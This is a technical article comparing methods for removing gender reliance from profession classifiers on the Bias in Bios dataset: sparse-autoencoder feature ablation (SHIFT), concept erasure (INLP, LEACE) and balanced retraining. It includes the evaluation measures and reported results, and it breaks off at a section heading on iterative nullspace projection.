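# Removing an Unwanted Attribute from a Classifier: Feature Ablation, Concept Erasure and Balanced Retraining Compared

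## The unwanted attribute, the data and the measures

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as biographies into professions. Ordinary training teaches it to use any pattern that improves its predictions. If most nurses in the training data are women, the classifier can learn to predict "nurse" from words that signal a woman. It will then do well on similar data but make mistakes on male nurses. Researchers have developed several ways to remove this reliance, most of which require a record of each subject's gender. Feature ablation, which switches off parts of the model's internal activity that a person judges irrelevant, does not require one. It is much less clear whether this is still an advantage when a few gender records are available.

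The attribute is the property the classifier should ignore, here gender. The task label is what the classifier should predict, here profession. An attribute label records the attribute's value for one example. A group is the set of examples that share both a task label and an attribute value, such as male nurses.

### The biographies

The standard test case comes from *Bias in Bios* by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019). They searched the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The classifier predicts the occupation from everything except the first sentence, which states it. They took gender from the pronouns, since people usually write such biographies in the third person. They acknowledge that this yields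 only two values and leaves out people whom neither fits.

Women make up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data, for example. A simple classifier based on which words occur recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, so women were 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who used such a tool to search for candidates would worsen the existing imbalance.

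The obvious remedy is scrubbing, which means deleting first names and pronouns before training. It narrowed the gaps between men and women and left accuracy about the same, but the remaining text still contained information about gender. On a scrubbed sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where guessing gives 50 per cent, new classifiers predicted gender with 65.5 and 68.2 per cent accuracy, depending on the type of model. They could still use words such as "women", "husband" and "mother", and so many words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it infeasible to delete them all. This is much of the case for intervening inside the model instead of in the text.

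In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) cut the dataset down to two professions to make the task as hard as possible. Their ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession coincide perfectly. Their balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They used the ambiguous set to train a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on the balanced set. Its predictions matched profession 61.9 per cent of the time and gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

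Because the four groups are equally large, these two numbers imply an average accuracy of about 99 per cent on the two groups in the training data and about 24.5 per cent on the other two. The second figure agrees with the 24.4 per cent that Marks and colleagues report for the worst group. The classifier had learned mostly gender and, to a small extent, profession.

The ambiguity is artificial, because the full dataset contains male nurses and female professors and Marks and colleagues deliberately left them out of training. They defend this choice by arguing that such examples may really be missing in some tasks, for instance when the inputs for each class come from a different source.

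### Representations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers called activations. Marks and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens in a biography at the second-to-last layer to get one vector for the whole biography.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors while the language model stays fixed. For a vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes a weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ and predicts a class from the sign. This literature uses probes in two ways that are easy to confuse. The classifier that needs repair is a probe trained to predict profession. The accuracy of a separate probe, trained to predict gender, indicates how easily gender can be predicted from the representation.

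Single activations rarely have a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without any labels, that rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each dictionary feature is active:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_D)+\mathbf{b}_E\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. (Marks and colleagues print this line without it, though the design they follow has it.) The decoder then adds up the directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$:

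$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}_D, \qquad \mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, $\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$, and the penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M have 64 times as many features as the vector has entries. Some features are easy to interpret. One activates on female-related words in biographies of women and makes the model more likely to produce "husband" or "née", and another activates on "RN" and "nurse".

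The leftover $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ matters even though it is small. Marks and colleagues put it at 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, though their appendix lists one component at 17 per cent. Switching off a feature subtracts $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$ from the vector but leaves $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ unchanged, so any information about gender that the model encodes there survives, however well a person chooses the features.

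### Three families of method

Feature ablation sets chosen dictionary features to zero, or to another fixed value, while the model runs. A person chooses the features by reading the text on which each one is active and deciding whether that feature is relevant to the task.

Concept erasure uses attribute labels to learn an edit of the representation. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as vectors that no longer predict the attribute but otherwise keep as much information as possible. Linear methods such as INLP and LEACE find the directions that carry the attribute and project them out.

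Balanced retraining refits the classifier, often only its last layer, on data in which every group is the same size or is weighted as if it were.

### Four kinds of supervision

How these methods compare depends on what the person applying them knows, and the phrase "without labels" covers several different situations.

At minimum, one has only task labels, such as biographies each marked professor or nurse. Knowing that gender is the unwanted attribute adds no data, but it lets a person remove pronouns or recognise a feature for female names as irrelevant. Marks and colleagues argue that feature ablation does not require knowing the attribute in advance, because the person can discover the unwanted signal while reading through the features.

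The next possibility is gender labels for the ambiguous set. These add almost no information, because every professor in that set is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the gender labels duplicate the profession labels. The last possibility is gender labels on examples from every group, which requires at least a few male nurses and female professors.

Only these last labels can tell gender and profession apart. On the ambiguous set, the rule "women are nurses" and the rule "people who write about patients are nurses" can make identical predictions, which gives them the same error under any loss function. A more sophisticated method doesn't help, because any statistic computed from the gender labels equals the same statistic computed from the profession labels. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), for example, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant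 guess at an attribute if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of that attribute. On the ambiguous set, giving men and women the same average representation also gives professors and nurses the same average, so linear erasure of gender removes the linear information about profession too.

An example of a male nurse shows which of the two rules is right, because they give different predictions for him. His task label corrects the classifier during training, while the attribute labels let someone find such examples, count them and give them more weight. In feature ablation, the person who inspects the features instead chooses between the rules using knowledge about the world that the training set lacks.

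### The measures

The same labels are also necessary for checking whether a repair worked, since most of the usual measures compare groups.

Balanced accuracy, as the term applies here, is the average of the accuracies on the four groups, which equals plain accuracy on the balanced set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. The gap in true positive rates compares men and women within one profession. For an attribute value $z$, its opposite $z'$ and a profession $y$, De-Arteaga and colleagues define

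$$\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y}=P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=z,\,Y=y), \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{z,y}=\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y}-\mathrm{TPR}_{z',y}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction. For the surgeons above, the gap for women is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points. To get a single number for all 28 professions, later papers take the root mean square: they square each gap, average the squares and take the root. Others report how strongly the gap correlates across professions with the share of women in each.

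An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how these measures behave. It compares three classifiers: one that predicts from gender alone, one that predicts by coin toss, and one that relies mostly on profession but still slightly on gender.

| Percentage correct | Follows gender | Tosses a coin | Mostly follows profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Female nurses | 100 | 50 | 90 |
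| Male nurses | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Female professors | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Gap for professors, men minus women | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy on the ambiguous set | 100 | 50 | 90 |

Balanced accuracy does not distinguish the classifier that follows gender from the coin, but worst-group accuracy does. The gap alone would rank the coin best, because the coin is equally inaccurate for men and women, so the gap needs to be reported with an accuracy measure. As the bottom row shows, someone who has only ambiguous data and picks the classifier that scores best on it will pick the one that follows gender. A method that needs no attribute labels for the repair therefore still needs some to check that the repair succeeded.

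Recoverability concerns the representation rather than the classifier's decisions. It is measured by how well a new probe, trained after the edit, can predict the attribute. The result depends heavily on the type of probe. In *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased word vectors with 100 per cent accuracy before the edit and 49.3 per cent after it. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent on the edited vectors. Linear erasure is meant only to prevent linear classifiers from recovering the attribute, so this result does not refute it, but a nonlinear classifier trained on the edited vectors could still use gender.

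*Null It Out* points out that an attribute can be unrecoverable over the whole dataset and still be recoverable within one profession, such as nurses. The gap in true positive rates is measured within professions, so a test on the pooled data can miss information relevant to it.

Finally, an edit can damage other uses of the model. This matters a lot if the same language model also has to write text, but hardly at all, beyond the loss in task accuracy, if the representation only feeds a profession classifier. Belrose and colleagues measure how many dimensions an edit removes and how much worse the language model becomes at predicting text. To erase part of speech from the language model BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. Because almost any interference does some harm, Belrose and colleagues also compare these edits with the removal of a random subspace. Even so, a drop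 in performance may only mean that the model needed the erased property. The effect also need not be harmful. In *Null It Out*, INLP raised the word vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489.

### Information present and information used

The fact that an attribute is recoverable does not imply that a classifier misuses it, though people usually need that inference. Recoverability can still seem like the deeper measure because a classifier cannot misuse an attribute that is absent.

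Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the second is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor. A probe recovers gender with perfect accuracy. A profession classifier that puts all its weight on the second number makes no errors in any group, and erasing the first number would not change its predictions. A classifier that puts its weight on the first number has a worst-group accuracy of zero, the worst case from the table. Gender is equally recoverable in both cases because the representation is the same, even though the classifiers differ in accuracy.

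Real networks behave similarly. In controlled synthetic tests, Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that a probe could extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it. They concluded that probing should not be used to pinpoint what a model relies on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a more direct test, in which the property is removed and the effect on the main task is measured. When Belrose and colleagues repeated that experiment on BERT with LEACE, removing part of speech hurt performance most at layer 11, whereas probes read part of speech best from earlier layers.

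A classifier can also use an attribute without producing a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that one of their networks gave attention weight to the word "women" even in occupations where men and women fared about equally. Attention weights are indirect evidence of use, so the finding is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a gap of zero as proof that the classifier ignores gender.

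The ranking of methods can therefore change with the measure. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on Bias in Bios after altering the training data in one of three ways. Subsampling drops examples until each profession has as many men as women, oversampling repeats examples to reach the same balance, and scrubbing is described above. They measured how easily a probe could extract gender, and how closely the gap in true positive rates tracked the share of women in each profession. They then retrained only the last layer and measured the gap again. Lower is better in every column.

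| Change to the training data | Extractability of gender | Correlation of gap with share of women | The same after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling does best by far on the classifier's behaviour, but scrubbing does best on the representation, which subsampling barely changes. The last column suggests why the representation still matters, since gender remained easy to extract after subsampling and a new last layer picked most of it up again. Orgad and colleagues call such a repair superficial, which is a little harsh. Another of their measures compares the true professions of men and women who received the same prediction, and there subsampling's improvement was almost unchanged by the retraining (9.45 without any change to the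 data, 1.22 with subsampling, 1.32 after the new layer).

Some of the gap can also return after erasure. Applying LEACE to the biographies reduced the root-mean-square gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased representation. No linear probe should have been able to find gender in that representation across the pooled data. Differences within single professions, which *Null It Out* warns about, are a likely explanation.

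An attribute's presence in a model and the model's use of it are still related in practice. Orgad and colleagues found that extractability correlated closely with biased behaviour when the task was working out whom a pronoun refers to, and more weakly when it was predicting professions. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) report that a training method that never receives demographic labels still left less demographic information in the model. High recoverability is therefore best read as a warning that the classifier may come to rely on the attribute again when someone retrains it. Worst-group accuracy and the gap are the measures to use for whether it relies on the attribute now.

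## Ablating dictionary features without attribute labels

The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so nothing in it shows whether a classifier should use profession or gender. Marks and colleagues proposed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person supplies this information. The person reviews a short list of the dictionary features that the classifier relies on, without seeing gender labels, and decides whether each one is relevant to telling professors from nurses.

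The procedure begins with the faulty classifier, a linear probe trained on the ambiguous set while Pythia-70M stays fixed. Marks and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders at 19 points in the language model. One covers the embeddings, the vectors that tokens have when they enter the model. The others cover three places in each of the six layers: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately; and the running total passed from one layer to the next. Each autoencoder's dictionary has tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read.

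### Scoring the features

A feature matters to the classifier if switching it off would change the classifier's loss. Let $m(x)=-\log C(y\mid x)$ be the loss on a biography $x$, where $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession $y$. The indirect effect of a feature with activation $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x)=m\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(a=0)\big)-m(x)$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(a=0)$ means running the model as usual but holding $a$ at zero. A large positive value means the classifier does worse without the feature.

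Running the model again for every feature would take too long. A shortcut called attribution patching multiplies the slope of the loss by the distance from the current activation to zero:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{atp}}=\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a}(0-a)$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features at once. ("Attribution" here means tracing an output to its causes in the network. It has nothing to do with the unwanted attribute.)

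The shortcut goes wrong where the loss has flattened out. Suppose, as an invented example, that $m=\max(0,\,1-a)$ and that $a=3$. Switching the feature off raises the loss from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. The slope at $a=3$ is zero, however, so the estimate is also zero and the feature looks useless. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slopes at $N$ points between zero and the current activation:

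$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\frac{k}{N}a}\right)(0-a)$$

Marks and colleagues use ten points. In the example, four of them (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) lie where the slope is −1, which gives an estimate of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, close to the true value. (Their printed formula omits the division by $N$, which makes every score ten times larger but doesn't change the ranking.) The method takes more compute because it needs several passes and cannot treat a feature and the later features that depend on it at the same time. When they checked both estimates against exact effects on a grammar task, attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated the effects in the first MLP and the early layers. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it.

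The same feature can be active on many words in a biography, so Marks and colleagues add up its effects over all the tokens, average the totals over the biographies, and keep the 67 features above a threshold. Marks describes the threshold as arbitrary in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (2024), a forum post about the method. The score measures only how much a feature helps the classifier on the ambiguous set and doesn't take gender into account. Gender features and profession features both help there, so the list contains both.

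### Reading the features and switching them off

Marks and colleagues looked at the passages on which each of the 67 features is most active and at the tokens whose probability changes most when the feature is turned off. The passages come from the Pile, a large, general collection of English text. Many of the features respond to gendered pronouns or names. A few respond to profession, including one for words about nursing and another for passages about science and academia. The researchers judged 55 of the features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

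Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on single neurons as a comparison but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. They asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. Randomly chosen features averaged only 52.8, so the features that matter for this task are unusually easy to interpret.

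The experiment doesn't test the claim that a person can choose the features without knowing the unwanted signal in advance. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, and they knew what to look for because they had built a dataset in which gender was the unwanted signal. Someone who didn't know might still have noticed several dozen features for pronouns and names, though this is a guess.

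Ablating the 55 features means holding all of them at zero on every token while the model runs. The linear probe can then be refit on the same ambiguous set with the features still at zero, though this step is optional. Neither step changes the language model's weights.

### The results

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several other classifiers, some of which had access to labels that SHIFT lacks. Concept bottleneck probing, which they adapted from work on medical images, also needs no gender labels. It relies on a person to list relevant concepts, rather than to remove irrelevant features as in SHIFT. They chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trained a probe whose only inputs are the similarities between a biography's vector and each keyword's vector.

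A "skyline" is a reference point with an unfair advantage, in this case access to gender labels on the balanced set. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used those labels to find which 55 of the 67 features contribute most to predicting gender, and ablated them. The neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons, but replaces their activations with averages instead of zeros. The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with its profession labels.

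All figures below are percentages on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's prediction matches the person's gender, so the ideal value is 50.

| Method | Profession | Worst group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
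| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

SHIFT removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels. In the forum post, Marks calls the final accuracy of 93 per cent as good as possible because it matches the oracle. The averages do match, but the oracle is slightly more accurate on the worst group, at 91.9 per cent against 89.0. The neuron skyline performs much worse even though it uses labels, which suggests that ablating dictionary features can achieve something that ablating the model's own neurons cannot.

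The feature skyline is harder to interpret. It has the same profession accuracy as SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues take as evidence that their judgements were good. But any two selections of 55 features from 67 share at least 43, so using labels to choose the features left little room for a different result.

Choosing features with gender labels gave a reported worst-group accuracy of 62.9, against 76.0 for SHIFT, which uses human judgement. But the 62.9 is inconsistent with the rest of its row. When the four groups are equally large, the average accuracy on male nurses and female professors equals the profession figure minus the gender figure plus 50, which is 84.2 here. If one of those two groups were at 62.9, the other would have to be at 105.5. The average for male professors and female nurses is 92.8, so neither of those groups could be at 62.9 either. Either the worst-group figure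 comes from a different sample of biographies or one of the three numbers is wrong. If the profession and gender figures are right, the worst-group accuracy could be anywhere from 68.4 to 84.2. SHIFT's 76.0 is in the middle of that range, so those two figures don't show which method did better.

A second reason for caution is that Marks and colleagues did not refit the probe for the feature skyline, although refitting raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 13 points. A fair comparison of choosing features by human judgement with choosing them by labels would refit the probe in both cases. Later benchmarks use labels to automate the choice.

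### Why refitting helps and what it risks

Refitting on the ambiguous set may seem odd, since training on that set caused the problem. It helps because the old probe was fitted to vectors that still contained gender. Take the earlier example of a representation with two numbers, where $g$ is 1 for a woman and $p$ is 1 for a nurse, and suppose the original probe predicts "nurse" whenever

$$4g+p-2.5>0$$

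This probe classifies female nurses and male professors correctly and everyone else incorrectly. Setting $g$ to zero for everybody gives nurses a score of −1.5 and professors a score of −2.5, so the probe classifies everyone as a professor. It no longer uses gender, but it is right only half the time, even though $p$ separates the professions perfectly. The probe gives $p$ too little weight and its threshold is in the wrong place. Refitting corrects both, because $p$ is now the only number that helps predict profession on the ambiguous set.

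The results fit this account. Calculated as before, SHIFT's accuracy on the two groups missing from the training data was 76.0% and 93.0% before refitting, and 89.0% and 93.2% after. A misplaced threshold would produce a gap like the one before refitting, because it favours one profession over the other.

In larger models, refitting improves profession accuracy more than ablation does. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Ablation lowered the gender figure from 79.5 to 51.6 but raised profession accuracy by only 3.2 points, and refitting added another 21.4. Ablation alone therefore stopped the classifier from following gender but left it poor at recognising professions, much like the probe in the example. On Pythia-70M, by contrast, ablation added 26.6 points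 and refitting 4.6.

Refitting the probe may bring the attribute back. On the ambiguous set, any leftover trace of gender predicts the label as well as profession does. If ablation shrinks $g$ to a twentieth of its size instead of removing it, a linear probe can undo that by making the weight on $g$ twenty times larger. Traces of gender could survive in features below the threshold, in the part of the vector that the dictionaries miss, or in a feature that the person kept because it also carries information about profession. Whether a probe uses these traces depends partly on its training. Marks and colleagues train theirs for a single pass over the data, which leaves little time for very large weights to develop.

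In their experiment, refitting did not restore the gender signal, and the gender figure fell from 54.0 to 52.0. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, it moved from 51.6 to 52.4 on Gemma-2-2B and from 52.8 to 51.3 on Gemma-2-9B. However, they could see this only because they had gender labels for the test data.

### Other ways to choose and remove features

Yin and colleagues mainly wanted to make the search for features cheaper. Their method, CircuitLasso, replaces the effect scores with a regression. They record the feature activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one layer and look for weights $\mathbf{A}$ that predict the profession label $y$:

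$$\hat{\mathbf{A}}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{A}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(y,\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{z}\big)+\lambda\|\mathbf{A}\|_1$$

The penalty $\lambda\|\mathbf{A}\|_1$ sets most of the weights to zero. They rank the remaining features by the size of their weights, pick out by hand the ones related to gender, and ablate those. As in SHIFT, the regression uses profession labels and a person judges which features relate to gender. The method requires no backward passes through the language model. On Pythia-70M the search took 36.5 seconds, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and on Gemma-2-9B it took 107.4 seconds, compared with 908.4. These times exclude reading the features, which is probably the slowest part.

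The table gives profession accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
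| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

With retraining, the worst-group accuracies of SHIFT and CircuitLasso differ by at most 1.2 points, and Yin and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy with less computation. On Gemma-2-9B, concept bottleneck probing matches CircuitLasso in the worst group and does slightly better than the oracle. The task is apparently too easy for a model of that size to show differences between the methods.

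Yin and colleagues report the same SHIFT accuracies for Pythia-70M as Marks and colleagues but count 49 selected features instead of 55, so the accuracies and the running times may come from different runs. They also report 91.4 for the oracle's worst group, where Marks and colleagues report 91.9. They say their gender column measures how well gender can be predicted from the representation, but in the rows they share with Marks and colleagues, it measures how often the classifier's predictions match gender, which is a much weaker test.

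Regression could also miss redundant features, because this kind of penalty tends to keep one of two features that carry the same information and drop the other. A feature for "she" could be left off the list because a feature for "her" is already on it, and a refitted probe could then use the "she" feature. The worst-group figures show no sign of this.

Ablation can also be used while fine-tuning the language model itself, not just when training a probe on top of it. The chosen features stay off at every training step, so training has to reduce the loss without them. This requires no attribute labels if a person picks the features by reading them. The attribute is more likely to come back than with a refitted probe, because fine-tuning can build a new representation of gender that the old dictionary does not cover.

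Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, change how features are removed. They argue that zeroing a feature targets the wrong part of the autoencoder. Each feature has two directions, an encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ that detects it and a decoder direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ that writes it back into the vector. Zeroing subtracts $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$. If the feature is inactive on an input, this subtracts nothing, even though $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ may still differ between men and women. Their method, Select-and-Project, combines the encoder directions of the selected features $S$ into a single direction and removes it from every input:

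$$\mathbf{u}=\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{u}$$

After this step, $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}'=0$ for every input. The weights $w_i$ come from a classifier trained to predict gender, so the method does need attribute labels. In the experiments, half of the images served as a reference set with gender labels.

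They tested it on photographs of celebrities, represented as vectors by CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space. The unwanted attribute was gender and the task was hair colour. They measured how far the gender mix of the top 500 search results departed from that of the whole dataset using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. They measured task performance by the worst group's area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance. Every row below that changes the vectors uses 16 features chosen with Stylist, which finds the features whose activations are distributed most differently for men and women.

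| Treatment | Skew in search results (lower is better) | Worst-group AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing the features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projecting out the encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Projecting out one weighted combination | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Zeroing the features reduced the skew, but the classifier could then barely recognise hair colour in the worst group. Bărbălau and colleagues explain that the features mix concepts, such as "human and male" or "human and female", so removing them also removes information about human faces, including hair. The weighted combination subtracts one feature from the other, which cancels the shared human part and leaves mostly the difference between male and female.

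They report that their method improves on ordinary zeroing by a factor of 3.2, based on comparing 0.079 with 0.260, the skew when a linear probe selects the features to zero. When Stylist selects the features, as in the table, zeroing has lower skew than the weighted projection. The advantage of the weighted projection is that it leaves hair colour intact.

One of Bărbălau and colleagues' selection methods ranked features by how closely their activations followed CLIP's similarity scores for captions such as "a photo of a male", without using the images' gender labels. Zeroing the selected features lowered the skew only from 0.114 to 0.101, and projecting out their encoder directions raised it to 0.165. An automatic substitute for labels can evidently miss the relevant features. A person inspecting the features might have chosen better, but Bărbălau and colleagues did not try that.

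In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) chose which features to ablate without having anyone judge them. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of names or professions and asked it to assign a gender, race or level of education to each. The aim was to reduce stereotyped answers about professions while keeping the model's ability to recognise which names are typical of which group. They ablated the top 100 features in each layer, chosen by either attribution or correlation. Attribution uses integrated gradients, as SHIFT does, to find the features with the largest effect on the answer. Correlation finds features that are active when a particular demographic label is present.

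Selecting features by attribution requires no attribute labels. Selecting them by correlation does require labels, but these come from the prompt or from the model's own answer, so no one has to annotate a dataset.

Shan and Mueller measured bias in the answers about gender and race as the KL divergence from an even split, and in the answers about education as the divergence from American labour statistics. Ablating features selected by their attribution scores on the task of assigning gender to names reduced gender bias by 6.1 per cent and raised accuracy on names by 0.8 per cent. The same method for race reduced bias by 34.2 per cent and accuracy by 2.1 per cent. For education, ablating features selected by attribution increased bias by 75.5 per cent, while ablating those selected by correlation reduced it by 30.7 per cent. After the ablation by attribution, the model put nearly every teacher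 at bachelor's level, regardless of the profession's real mix of degrees.

The failure on education makes sense, because an attribution score shows that the model uses a feature, not whether it should. If a model has correctly learned which jobs need a doctorate, its features for that knowledge will also score highly. In SHIFT, a person can keep such features, as Marks and colleagues did with those for nursing and academia. But interpreting the features might have been difficult here, because the top ones mostly responded to formal language, technical terms and academic phrasing, and rarely to explicit mentions of any group. A person would have little evidence for deciding whether a feature for formal prose is a stereotype about race.

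### What takes the place of the labels

SHIFT therefore depends on features whose relevance is obvious. Marks says that interpreting the features was trivial in the biography experiment. He contrasts it with a classifier that should pick out true statements but may have learned to pick out statements that intelligent people believe. The two properties coincide wherever people know the answer. The person applying SHIFT would have to separate features for "true" from features for "true according to smart humans", which is as hard as the original problem, and he expects this step to fail completely. One reader of the post suggested automating the choice with DivDis, a method that trains several classifiers to rely on different information, but someone would still need labeled validation data to choose the best classifier.

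The other substitute for labels is the Pile, a corpus of general text that mentions male nurses, female professors and many women in contexts unrelated to nursing. Marks divides the problem into two versions. In the hard version, only the ambiguous biographies are available. In the relaxed version, biographies of male nurses and female professors are also available, but without their professions labeled. Both versions allow general text such as the Pile, and Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to the hard one.

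A commenter objected that the Pile must contain examples on which a classifier based on gender and one based on profession would disagree. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature activates on "she" in Pile texts about engineers and queens as well as nurses, they can tell that it tracks gender rather than profession. The commenter concluded that SHIFT is closer in spirit to the relaxed version.

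Marks replied that he strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone, since some of them are plainly active only on female pronouns. He granted that such data could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but called this "a bit of a crazy hypothesis anyway". He said that ruling out such alternatives might be a more serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour, but he saw no fundamental reason why disambiguating data would be necessary.

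His reply is convincing for this dataset. In the ambiguous set, gender and profession coincide across whole biographies but not across single words. "She" and "patients" are different tokens even if every biography that contains one also contains the other, so a feature active on only one of them is easy to identify. A later replication, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, found that the result depends on features of this kind. The reply would be much weaker for an attribute that shows only in the style or content of a whole text, because no single word in the ambiguous examples would distinguish the two explanations.

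The reply also leaves out the Pile's role in training the dictionaries. Marks and colleagues trained them on about two billion tokens from it, which determines what features a person can inspect. A dictionary trained only on the ambiguous biographies might still have separate features for pronouns and for medical words, for the same reason as above, but it might also merge broader signals of gender and profession into one. SHIFT therefore needs a general corpus in which the attribute and the task vary separately. This is different from needing attribute labels, since nobody marked the gender of anyone in the Pile and the probe never trains on it. Such text is plentiful for gender and profession, but there may be none for a rare medical condition and the scanner that one hospital uses to detect it.

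## Erasing a labelled attribute with INLP and LEACE

Feature ablation depends on a person recognising the features that carry the attribute. Linear erasure finds the attribute from labels, so nobody has to interpret features, and it can remove a signal spread across the representation. However, if the attribute and the task are correlated in the data used to fit the eraser, it also removes part of the task signal. On the ambiguous set described earlier, that loss was total.

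### Iterative nullspace projection

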